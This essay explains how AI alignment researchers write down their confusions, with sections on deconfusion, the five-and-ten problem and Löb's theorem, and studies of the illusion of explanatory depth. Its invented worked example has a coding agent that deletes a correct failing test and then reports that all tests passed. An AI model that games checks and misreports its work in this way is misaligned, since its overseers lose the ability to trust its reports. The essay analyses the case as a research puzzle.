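# Writing Out What You Do Not Understand in Research Notes and Public Posts

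## What counts as a confusion, and why researchers write it down

Researchers who study AI agents depend on a few everyday words, such as "agent", "goal", "value" and "optimization", and several of them admit that they cannot say precisely what these words mean. One of their habits is to write confusion statements, which are sentences or paragraphs, in a private notebook or a public post, that describe as exactly as possible what the writer does not understand. The habit is found mostly in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent that reasons, decides and pursues goals. Public confusion statements usually appear on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people in that field publish.

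John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), came to the subject partly through the bacterium E. coli. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalled that biologists describe the cell as collecting information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions to get what is good for it. They also know a good deal about how the cell works. A molecule on its surface gains phosphate groups when it meets sugar and loses them at a steady rate. A second process returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline if the sugar level stays constant, so the number tracks whether sugar is increasing. The cell keeps swimming while sugar increases, but when sugar falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

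That description doesn't include any goals. The biologists' models are dynamical systems, rules for how quantities change over time, and Wentworth complains that nobody has a way to start from such a system and derive the goals and world-model that biologists read into it. Biologists understand each other when they say that a cell "wants" sugar, but nobody has said what in the chemistry would make the claim true.

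### Ignorance, uncertainty and confusion

Some gaps in knowledge are much simpler than that one. In the same interview, Wentworth put the number of genes in E. coli at 30,000, which the transcript corrects to about 4,400. This was ignorance, since anyone could look up the answer.

When people are uncertain about something, the answer may not exist yet, but they know what it would look like. An engineer may not know whether a satellite will reach orbit, but knows what reaching orbit means. Wentworth uses satellites to contrast uncertainty with confusion in *The Plan* (2021), a statement of his research priorities. People who launch satellites know which questions to ask, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore and how to split the job into parts. For agency and alignment, he writes, researchers can make up answers to all four, but none seem likely to hold for new kinds of system.

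A person is confused about a topic when their ideas about it are unclear or conflict, so that more facts alone would not settle the question. The LessWrong post *We are confused about agency* similarly distinguishes confusion from "uncertainty" and "ignorance", defining it as a lack of the right concepts to begin talking about a topic, although its author doubts that agency is such a case.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, distinguishes confusion from ignorance in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, a June 2021 LessWrong post. If a textbook answers every question a reader has, the reader will still feel confused, in the ordinary sense of the word, until they study it. Shimi grants that this feeling is real but leaves it out of his account because study alone will remove it.

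Nate Soares gives an example in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), written when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 understood this no better. By twenty, he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians had worked hard to develop. Soares calls both the child and the mathematicians of 1700 confused. Under Shimi's stricter rule, only the mathematicians qualify, since only the child could have looked up the answer in a book.

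A researcher cannot always tell which of the two positions is theirs. Wentworth's other early puzzle, about financial markets, is an example. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that nobody can reliably extract money from a market. The coherence theorems of decision theory seem to imply that any trading system with that property maximizes expected utility, meaning that it acts as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the option with the highest average score. Together, the two ideas suggest that a market has a utility function, and Wentworth went looking for it. He eventually found a result in economics, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even ideal markets need not have a utility function.

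The conflict came from the theorems' unstated assumption that a system's preferences do not depend on how it reached its present position. A market's preferences can depend on that history. Suppose the traders in a market hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. They may now be willing to exchange the shares one for one, or two for one, depending on which traders grew rich along the way. A published result exposed the assumption, which more price data would not have done, so part of the puzzle turned out to be ignorance after all. The rest was conceptual, because if something can resist exploitation without a utility function, the accepted picture of an ideal agent needs repair.

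### Where the vocabulary comes from

The habit of noticing one's own confusion goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher whose essays on reasoning formed much of LessWrong's early culture. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), he describes a stranger in a chatroom who said that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky had read that ambulance crews must take every caller to hospital, but he explained the discrepancy by supposing that the paramedics knew best. The stranger later reported that the friend had invented the whole story.

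Yudkowsky concludes that his unease was evidence and that he ignored it. He thinks people do this easily because the feeling comes as "a quiet strain in the back of your mind" and not as an alarm. This is one anecdote, which he says time has blurred, and a commenter under the essay objected that people remember the hunches they wrongly ignored better than the hunches that came to nothing. "Confusion" also had a different meaning at this stage. It meant a mismatch between a belief and a report, and one more fact, that the friend had lied, cleared it up.

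The later meaning appears in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), where Yudkowsky discusses the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can agree on everything anyone could hear or measure there and still argue about the answer. Yudkowsky writes that people who prove they are confused may not feel any less confused. Someone who has carefully defined "sound", or proved that the dispute is empty, may still feel that the question needs an answer.

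He proposes to explain how a mind comes to produce the question, until the confusion breaks into "smaller pieces not themselves confusing". For the tree, he offers what he calls a metaphorical sketch of a neural network whose central unit represents the category. Even after every observable feature has a value, the central unit has yet to settle, and from the inside that feels like an open question about the forest. In *Righting a Wrong Question*, published a day later, he adds a procedure, which is to trace the causes of the belief backwards. This leads either to a real phenomenon or to one's own confusion, and both count as answers.

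In the 2018 update, Soares used the word "deconfusion" to mean, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Such research need not have an immediate use. His example is logical induction, MIRI's theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Nobody at MIRI had been able to write down such a theory a few years earlier, and Soares was more excited by that progress than by the particular algorithm.

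LessWrong now records two uses of "deconfusion", a narrow one for this branch of alignment research and a broad one for any domain. Shimi uses the broad sense, describing deconfusion as reducing the object of thought to ideas that are less confused and better understood, "with an application in mind". The application can be anything, including curiosity, and it determines how clear the ideas need to be. For example, a researcher comparing two neural networks may need a different version of "goal" from one describing bacteria. Shimi had meant to call the post "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'" but dropped the title after talking to Soares, because the account had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

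### Why a young field meets the problem so often

In an established science, someone has usually done this work already, and students inherit the result without noticing it. Alignment researchers have little such work to build on. Carrick Flynn described a similar problem in the neighbouring field of AI strategy in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post now labelled "No longer endorsed". He wrote that the field's bottleneck was a set of entangled and under-defined questions, and he called the remedy "disentanglement research". The EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* entry reserves the term for areas that still lack settled concepts, questions and methods.

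Such a field cannot simply define its terms one at a time. Wentworth compares its position to Newton's in the 1660s. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the simple relation between them, F = ma, was the sign that he had them right. Wentworth expects the same of agency, optimization, intelligence and world-models. Until researchers know how these concepts relate, any definition of one relies on others that are just as vague.

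Research can continue while a confusion remains unresolved, which is part of the trouble. Researchers who ask whether a neural network is modular, meaning that it divides into parts that interact little with each other, usually apply a standard measure from graph theory. Wentworth told Filan, who has used such measures, that they are good enough to flag a very modular system but do not feel like the right way to talk about modularity. He would expect a theorem about the wrong notion of modularity to need many assumptions and prove little. A poor concept can therefore lead to a run of weak results without stopping research.

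The problem does not clear up quickly either. Four years after his first plan, Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* still gave sorting out "fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction" as the first step. But his statements of confusion had become narrower and easier for a reader to start working on. In 2021 he asked whether E. coli is an agent. In 2025 he wrote that his mathematics may show which quantities belong in a system's large-scale laws, as temperature belongs in the laws of gases, but shows little about how those quantities relate to one another.

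### Why writing it down is part of the work

Shimi's central observation is that confusion is seldom obvious. A researcher has a nagging feeling but can't say clearly what it is about, and the signs are easy to miss. One sign he lists is changing the meaning of a concept from one point to the next without realizing it. Saying clearly what is wrong is already part of deconfusion. Soares makes nearly the same point when he writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

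Researchers write a confusion down because nobody can act on a vague unease. To put it in a sentence, they have to name a particular concept and explain where it fails, which rules out other things that might have been wrong. They can then try the sentence on a new case, and a colleague can dispute it. First attempts will be bad, since a person who is still confused has only confused concepts to write with. Shimi expects this. In reply to a reader, he described an iterative process in which one builds a crude definition, uses it to locate some of the confusion, then builds a better or different one.

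Soares's update gives an example. He starts from the loose idea that some alignment difficulties arise only when an AI system is "reasoning about the real world", so the Go program AlphaGo, which deals only with a board, does not raise them. He then tries to define the phrase. It cannot mean considering possibilities that include the true physical universe, because ancient humans reasoned well without any idea that physical equations describe it. It could mean building representations of the whole of reality, but that does not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would count and a chessboard would not. Soares says that his questions are probably confused, and that he is only pointing towards whatever prevents him from naming the problem. Even so, the reader learns two definitions that fail and a counterexample to each.

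A dated note written before a confusion is resolved also preserves a record of what the confusion was. Soares notes that once somebody has cleared up a confusion, the new understanding usually sounds obviously true, and it becomes hard to show that anyone ever lacked it. He apologizes that his own academic papers do a poor job of saying what he had been confused about before.

Shimi and Soares generalize from their own research and from history, not from experiments. The history is better evidence for writing confusions down than for publishing them. Soares's main case is Michael Faraday, who could pass on his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and found the mathematical language for it, and he would have had much less to go on without the notes. Yet Soares uses the example to defend MIRI's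 decision to keep most of its research private. He argued that most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and he doubted that half-confused thoughts would help a wide audience.

### The forms the writing takes

A confusion list is a list of confusion statements that its owner keeps adding to and revising. In *The Plan*, Wentworth published items for one, ranging from whether E. coli has a utility function to how to tell that an agent is "trying to help" another. A research log is a dated record of what a researcher tried, expected, saw and failed to understand. An open-question post is a public post that mainly asks a question the author cannot answer. In June 2021, for instance, the LessWrong user TurnTrout asked how to quantify the alignment between players in simple two-player games. The post takes about a minute to read and has drawn 59 comments. Shortform posts,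 which LessWrong now calls quick takes, are short, informal notes that people publish under their own names, often well before they have enough for an essay.

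## Turning a vague sense of confusion into a written statement

A colleague could do little with a note that says "I'm confused about what the AI wants." Several researchers describe habits that turn such a note into a question someone else could work on. These habits can be arranged in seven steps: spotting the confusion, writing the claim one wants to make, finding a concrete case, separating observations from inferences, replacing the key word with a description, writing down the beliefs that conflict, and saying what an answer would look like. The habits come from researchers' accounts of their own work, not from experiments.

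An invented example accompanies the steps. A researcher has spent a week watching a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs programs without supervision, and she has written the note about what the AI wants.

### Spotting the confusion

Because people often miss their own confusion, Shimi lists some forms it takes:

- People say one thing about the topic and later the opposite, as competing intuitions take turns.
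- They have so many different intuitions about it that they cannot find a common core.
- They keep a word but shift its meaning, like a debater who retreats to a safer claim under criticism, except that here people play the trick on themselves.
- Their intuitions cover only a tiny fraction of the cases that the concept should apply to.
- They argue about the concept with someone and never find the point on which the disagreement turns.
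- The available words seem to divide up the world in the wrong way, and adding one new word would not help.

A writer can find contradictions by comparing last week's notes with today's, and can spot a shifting meaning by writing a synonym above each use of the word in a draft.

A failed prediction is easier to notice because it happens at a definite moment. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, the essayist Gwern advises people to predict things constantly and to ask what it means when they turn out wrong. They have to make the prediction before they see the result, since almost any result can seem natural afterwards.

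People also miss confusion out of deference. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Alex Turner (2022) recalls that he used to skip over the confusing parts of comments by high-status authors because he assumed he was misreading them. He now allows himself to think that the author is wrong. When he read that dogs do not need to learn to salivate at the sight of food, he doubted that a dog's brain could come with a ready-made food detector. About eight minutes of searching led him to Pavlov's lectures, which describe puppies raised on milk alone that did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat. It is worth searching before going on to the later steps because some confusion, like Turner's, comes from missing information and can be resolved by finding it.

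The feeling can also be a false alarm. Gwern spent a long time collecting examples of what seemed to be a general statistical idea, "unsorting", then decided the resemblance among them was a coincidence and wrote an essay saying so.

The imaginary researcher finds two signs of confusion in her notes. On Monday she wrote that the agent was trying to help, and on Thursday that it only cared about its score. She had also predicted that it would repair a faulty program, but it did something else.

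### From a claim to a concrete case

Next, she has to write down the claim she is tempted to make, even if she suspects it is wrong, because a claim, unlike a topic such as "what the AI wants", can be false.

People usually fail at this step by putting it off. In 2019 Daniel Filan suggested that Turner diagram the whole alignment problem. Turner was uncomfortable because he would not know where some of the problems belonged, and he told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first. He later called this a rationalization, since nobody ever feels ready. Each problem he could not place could have become a confusion statement.

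The researcher writes, "The AI wants its tests to pass and doesn't care whether the program works."

A claim like that can sound meaningful without being about anything in particular, so the writer needs to give an example. Turner describes a chat message he wrote about how the parts of a mind might bargain with each other. In it, he claimed that some simpler circuits could keep their influence by deferring to a market's prediction. He then tried to work out how this would work for one simple value, "don't steal", but couldn't, and concluded in the same message, "I don't really know what I'm talking about here." He warns that when no example comes to mind, the writer's assumptions may contradict each other without the writer noticing.

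Turner prefers cases that really happened. If a friend says, "I'm terrible at dating", he can only offer reassurance, but if the friend describes meeting Alice at a party, running out of things to say and making an excuse to leave, they can try to work out why that happened. An invented case is weaker because its author may have left out details that did not fit the claim. An example such as "suppose the AI wants to pass a test" does not count as a case because it only repeats the claim in other words.

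The researcher finds the source of her confusion in Tuesday's log. An online shop's program charged for delivery on an order of exactly $50, so a test that expected free delivery failed. She had told the agent to get the program working. The agent deleted the test and reported that all tests passed.

### Taking the interpretation out

When people talk to him, Turner labels what they say as observation or inference. "People often say they're afraid to die" is an observation. The claim that people are hard-wired to fear death is an inference, though it is often mistaken for an observation. Writers can label their own drafts the same way, since their confusion may come from an inference they have been treating as data. A sentence labeled as an observation is mislabeled if it contains a verb such as "wants", "tries" or "knows", because nobody saw that happen.

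In the researcher's notes, the deletion and the report are observations, while "It wanted the tests to pass" and "It knew the test was right" are inferences. She had not thought to question the second inference until she had to mark it.

The next step is to replace the word causing the confusion with a description. In *danger of suggestive terminology*, an essay on his website, Turner lists terms in AI research that imply conclusions nobody has argued for, among them "agent", "optimal", "reward" and "hallucination". "Reward" suggests something that the system finds attractive, when it may only be a number that training uses to change the system. He quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who call the main loop of a program "understand". McDermott wanted them to call it G0034 and then see whether they could convince anyone that it implements some part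 of understanding.

Turner offers two replacements for "optimal". One is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", which describes the state training leaves a system in. The other describes the highest expected utility relative to the beliefs that somebody ascribes to a particular entity. A system could have one of these properties without the other. A writer who finds two such descriptions for one word has found an example of the shifting meaning on Shimi's list.

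Turner concedes that some of these terms are useful and that researchers need them to communicate, so he recommends the long forms at least for private thought. He also finds it odd that people say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", do not know what those are, and therefore plan to work on deconfusion. His criticism is reasonable, because the worry may come from the word alone. Writers can test this by describing the system without the word. If they are still worried, the worry was probably about more than the word. Writing a formula is not enough to remove the vagueness, since premature mathematics can give a vague word a symbol without making its meaning clearer.

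For "wants", the researcher borrows an idea from Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety*. A thermostat seems to pursue a temperature, but only while it is connected to a heater. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it turns on the cooling when the room is cold and makes the room colder still. Levine contrasts it with an agent that keeps succeeding after such changes. The researcher therefore replaces "wants X" with "still brings X about when somebody changes what it takes to get X", which makes her claim a prediction about what the agent will do in situations she has not yet seen.

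### The conflict and the shape of an answer

She then has to write out each of the conflicting beliefs as a full sentence, so that she can see which she might have to give up. Turner reports a good example from Quintin Pope, who asked why neuroscientists do not "wirehead" themselves by directly stimulating their own brains' reward systems. Evolution cannot have given humans an aversion to wireheading in particular, since their ancestors met nothing closer to it than drugs and masturbation. Yet people who know how it could be done still avoid it. Something must explain why human values carry over so well to a situation that evolution never prepared humans for, and Pope took this as a starting point for thinking about AI. Turner eventually gave this line of thought about a 5% chance of leading directly to a solution of the alignment problem.

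Sometimes a belief conflicts with a whole argument. When an argument has an obviously false conclusion, Gwern asks which premise is wrong and treats the argument as a proof against that premise. If the writer cannot find conflicting beliefs, the problem may be plain ignorance or uncertainty.

The researcher returns to the sentence "It knew the test was right." The shop's written rule gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more. An agent that had misread the rule as "more than $50" would think the test was a mistake, and might delete it to get the program right. The deletion therefore doesn't establish that the agent knew the test was right and had a bad aim. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model and a goal, and that without further assumptions nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, even in principle. The researcher's belief that she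 can find out what the agent wants by watching it now conflicts with her belief that anything she could watch would fit more than one answer.

The last step is to say what an answer would look like, so that a reader would recognize one. Levine does this for his open problems. One is how many experiments an observer needs to recover an agent's model of its environment to a given accuracy. The answer would be a number or a formula, and Levine suggests starting with diagrams of two variables. Few confusion statements can be that exact, but the writer can usually name some kinds of answer or rule some out. A writer who can't should say so in the statement, just as Turner advises people to say when they don't know what their own proposal would achieve.

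Part of the researcher's problem turns out to be ordinary uncertainty. She can put the shop's rule in the agent's instructions, ask the agent to restate it, and see whether it still deletes the test. The rest goes into her confusion statement:

> A coding agent deleted a correct test and reported that all tests passed. Either it misread the shop's rule and was trying to produce a working program, or it read the rule correctly and was trying to produce a clean report. I can test whether it misread the rule, but other pairs of belief and aim will fit whatever the agent does next. What else would have to be true of the agent for one pair to be right? An answer could be a feature inside the agent that differs between the pairs, an assumption about such agents that leaves only one pair, or an argument that there is no fact about which pair is right.

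Two readers may still disagree about the answer, but about the same question. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that gives an answer of the second kind to a simpler problem, in which the observer already knows the agent's goal. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which of them works. The observer varies the probability of the condition and notes where the agent switches treatments, which gives an equation for the agent's estimates of how well the treatments work. With enough such changes, the observer can recover the agent's whole causal model of whatever affects its goal, provided the agent chooses nearly optimally throughout. The theorem does not settle the researcher's question, because she does not know her agent's goal, but she can learn from it one assumption that would be sufficient.

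### The five-and-ten problem

Researchers in agent foundations have stated one real confusion, about choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note, much more precisely than this. They wrote it as a proof in which a reader can point to the line that causes the problem.

In ordinary language, the 5-and-10 problem sounds like a riddle. In a version given in the LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10*, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 reasons, "I know that I'm a money-optimizer", so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be more money than the $10, and therefore it should take the $5. This reasoning is wrong, but readers can disagree about why. One LessWrong commenter replied that being a money-optimizer is an empirical matter, and that an agent that saw itself take the $5 would learn that it was not one.

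Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that such reasoning was a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Two readers asked for a concrete, formal version of the intuition. Slepnev answered with an agent that receives a proof from a malicious source, finds it valid, and makes a bad choice because of it.

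The version by Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a published survey of what makes it hard to theorize about agents that are part of their own environment, needs no malicious source. It consists of two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, spends some time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

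(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and return 10, because taking $10 yields $10.

### Löb's theorem and the proof, line by line

The arrow in these statements is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. Any implication with a false first part therefore counts as true, including "if Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5".

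The argument also requires statements about proofs. Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, can express them because numbers can encode proofs. For any sentence P, the system has a sentence, written □P, which means that P has a proof in the system. Levine distinguishes □P, which can be a step in a proof within the system, from the claim, made from outside, that the system proves P.

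Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P. This is surprising because people who trust the system believe that whatever it proves is true, so they believe □P → P for every P, and they might expect the system to be able to prove this too. But it can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. If P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

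The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose that S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, and from these two it can prove P. By the theorem's hypothesis, if P has a proof, then P. So the system has shown that if S has a proof, then P, which is equivalent to S. S therefore has a proof, and P follows.

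For the two notes, let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The second half is strange because it links taking the $10 to getting nothing. The agent knows both programs, so it can reason as follows.

1. Suppose □P, that is, suppose P has a proof.
2. The search will then find a proof in which x is greater than y, and the agent returns 5. So A = 5.
3. The universe returns 5 when the agent does. So U = 5, which makes "A = 5 → U = 5" true.
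4. The agent returns only one value, so "A = 10" is false. This makes "A = 10 → U = 0" true.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give P. So the system has proved □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
7. The search finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. P is true because the agent takes $5 and gets $5, and because "A = 10" is false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and point out that more thinking does not help the agent escape it. More time even hurts, since an agent that gave up early would have taken the $10 by default.

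The argument looks circular, but the fault in the five-and-ten agent must lie somewhere other than Löb's theorem, because the same theorem can lead programs to a good result. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose there is a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each would find it and cooperate, so what it proves would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the two programs cooperate.

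### Objections to the proof

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, questions the step that appears here as line 2. Even if a proof of P exists, the agent might first find a different proof, for instance that the $10 is better, and stop there. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier. This objection does not affect the program above, because a proof that the $10 is better changes nothing there. Only a proof with x greater than y makes a difference, and any such proof leads to the $5.

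The objection does apply to an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, whichever note that proof favours. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default. If their agent instead tried short proofs first and took whichever note looked better, it would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But they add that this depends on the universe being simple. Replacing the universe with a program that behaves the same way but is harder to predict would lengthen the honest proof but barely lengthen the spurious one, so the agent could find the spurious one first.

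Line 2 also assumes that the agent has time to find the proof of P, whereas Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. It is harder to determine how long the search has to be, and Levine lists an explicit threshold for two resource-limited FairBots as an open problem.

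### The hidden assumption

To find out what it would get by taking the $10, the agent looks for an implication that starts with "A = 10". Its designer has tacitly assumed that if the agent can prove "if I take this action, I get y", then taking the action would bring y. This assumption fails at line 4, where "A = 10 → U = 0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10. "A = 10 → U = 10" is also provable, directly from the universe's code. The system can prove both without contradicting itself because "A = 10" is false. The agent therefore cannot use these implications to work out what the $10 is worth.

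The assumption is harmless for the action the agent takes. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein used this to work out which designs are at risk. An agent is safe if it only needs to prove that its chosen action reaches a fixed goal, such as at least $7, because the first part of its implication is true. An agent that compares actions is at risk because it has to consider some that it will not take. An agent that gives up a fallback option only for something provably better can fail in the same way, for example when the fallback is $10.

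Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain it will not take the $10, it gives that action probability zero, and the usual formula for what follows from taking it divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the formula work again, but the answers can still be bad. In one example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that going right would mean it was insane, with many other bad consequences, so it always goes left, regardless of what the right path is like.

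An agent could also try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, treats this as the counterpart of the "chicken rule", which makes a proof-based agent take a different action if it proves that it will take a particular one. Random trials give the agent real data, but it may not learn from them what would happen if it took the action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

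The right answer is obvious to a person looking at the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this person has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine replacing the agent with a different one. The agent inside the problem cannot observe any such division. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the mystery isn't resolved by saying that there are no correct answers about untaken actions and agents simply invent them, because real agents do something when they make decisions, and people have no trouble taking the $10. A person might make an absurd prediction, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", and still choose well.

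The confusion can now be stated in a few sentences. An agent should judge each action using everything it knows, and it may know which action it will take. If it does know, and it relies on logical implication, it can prove any outcome for the other actions. An answer would be a rule that assigns $10 to taking the $10, even when the agent can prove it will not take it. The rule would also have to work without someone outside separating the agent from its world.

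Later work has at least made the assumption explicit. In classical game theory, the other players' policies stay fixed when one player considers a different move. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for several agents that learn about each other, drops this assumption for agents whose policies may depend on one another, and explicitly defines how the rest of the world would respond. Under its definition, an agent that considers an action its own policy gives zero probability has to infer that it is in a universe other than the actual one.

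## Whether writing exposes gaps and hidden assumptions: reports and experiments

A line-by-line proof exposed the hidden assumption in the five-and-ten problem, but most research notes are in prose, where a paragraph can read well with a step missing. Many writers say they find out what they don't understand by writing ordinary prose. Since 2002, psychologists have tested a version of this by asking people to explain zippers, toilets and trade policy. People rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, but part of the drop is a general loss of confidence that isn't tied to any particular gap.

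### Writing a hypothesis too early

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes his method in *Learning By Writing* (2022). He first picks a claim that might be true and would matter if it were. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces on it and talks to people who know more. Then, long before he is qualified to have an opinion, he writes a hypothesis and defends it as boldly as he can, which "generally fails almost immediately". He lists the weaknesses in his case, picks one subquestion to read about, and revises his claim or switches sides. He repeats this cycle many times, and asks others for criticism only when he can no longer easily tear the hypothesis apart himself.

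His example is the claim that human life has gotten gradually and consistently better throughout history. He read parts of two books that defend it, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and looked for critics, who mostly argued that hunter-gatherers had been peaceful. He then wrote that life had improved throughout history. Good data covered only the last few hundred years, but he thought that hunter-gatherers had been very violent and that one should assume the earliest times fit the same trend.

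After writing this down, he could list its problems. All his charts came from books that might be biased, and he had only skimmed the critics. Even if hunter-gatherers were violent, he also had to consider the rest of their lives, which Wikipedia described favorably. His draft had used violence as a proxy for overall quality of life without saying so.

Karnofsky next wrote out the opposite hypothesis, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, and that agriculture had destroyed them. To defend this he had to study the evidence on gender relations and violence, and he ended up rejecting both hypotheses. Gender relations among hunter-gatherers seem to have been bad. Violence was high, and it probably got worse after agriculture developed, before it declined. If so, violence didn't follow the single trend he had assumed in his first draft.

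Karnofsky reports that after reading he constantly feels he knows what he thinks, but notices he doesn't as soon as he starts to write. Writing also changes what he reads. After writing that a huge number of charts showed recent improvement, he could see that checking the weakest part of his case would be a better use of time than studying any one chart closely.

His account is less clear about how much of this is due to writing. He found the problem with violence at the fourth step, when he was deliberately looking for weaknesses, and he allows conversation instead of writing at the third. He compares his method with reading a lot and retaining little, rather than with thinking equally hard without writing.

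Other writers disagree about when the gap shows. Andy Matuschak, who publishes his working notes online, writes in *Writing forces sharper understanding* that it is hard to summarize something you don't sharply understand, so the gap should appear during the writing. He also quotes Sönke Ahrens, who wrote a book on note-taking and thinks people can fool themselves with incomprehensible words but will notice at the next step, when they try to connect the note with others. Alex Turner's experience fits Ahrens's view better, since Turner noticed the gap in his claim about bargaining circuits only when he tried it on an example.

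All of these people describe successes. A writer who finishes a text without noticing what is missing has nothing to report, so personal accounts can't show how often writing fails to expose a gap.

### Lavoisier's drafts

Old drafts avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on anyone's memory. The historian Frederic Holmes studied the laboratory notebooks of the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier and, later, the drafts of his published papers. Jodi Schneider's *QOTD* (2017) collects passages from Holmes's 1987 article and from two later writers who used it. Holmes found that Lavoisier wrote many versions of his papers and worked out his eventual positions gradually as he revised. In Randy Moore's summary of the case, Lavoisier wrote at least six drafts of one paper over at least six months, and his theory of respiration did not appear until the fifth.

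Holmes admitted that he could not always tell whether a new thought had come while Lavoisier was writing the passage he later changed, immediately afterwards, or after he had spent some time on something else. Holmes considered the timing less important than the fact that the new ideas were "consequences of the effort to express ideas" and to gather supporting information on paper.

The drafts establish the order of events, but Holmes's statement about their cause is his interpretation. In six months Lavoisier could have got an idea from an experiment or a conversation and added it to the next draft. The drafts also show what he added, but not whether he had felt that something was missing. If writing did lead him to the theory, he needed more than four complete attempts, so a single page of notes probably won't expose a deep confusion.

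### Explaining a zipper

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the standard experiment in 2002 to study the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how something works in more depth than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

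The participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Researchers who later used the data from two of the studies calculated an effect size of d = 0.49, meaning the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. Participants overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Asking what makes something an agent is more like asking how a zipper works than asking for the name of a capital, so researchers who study agents work on the kind of topic where the illusion is strongest.

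One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English speakers use the same words for both. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A researcher who uses the word "goal" without difficulty in conversation could easily assume they also know how goals work.

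Other researchers have found the illusion in other groups and on other topics. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in children from kindergarten to fourth grade. Humiston (2023), in the MIT thesis *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, replicated the drop for political policies with a much larger sample than earlier studies.

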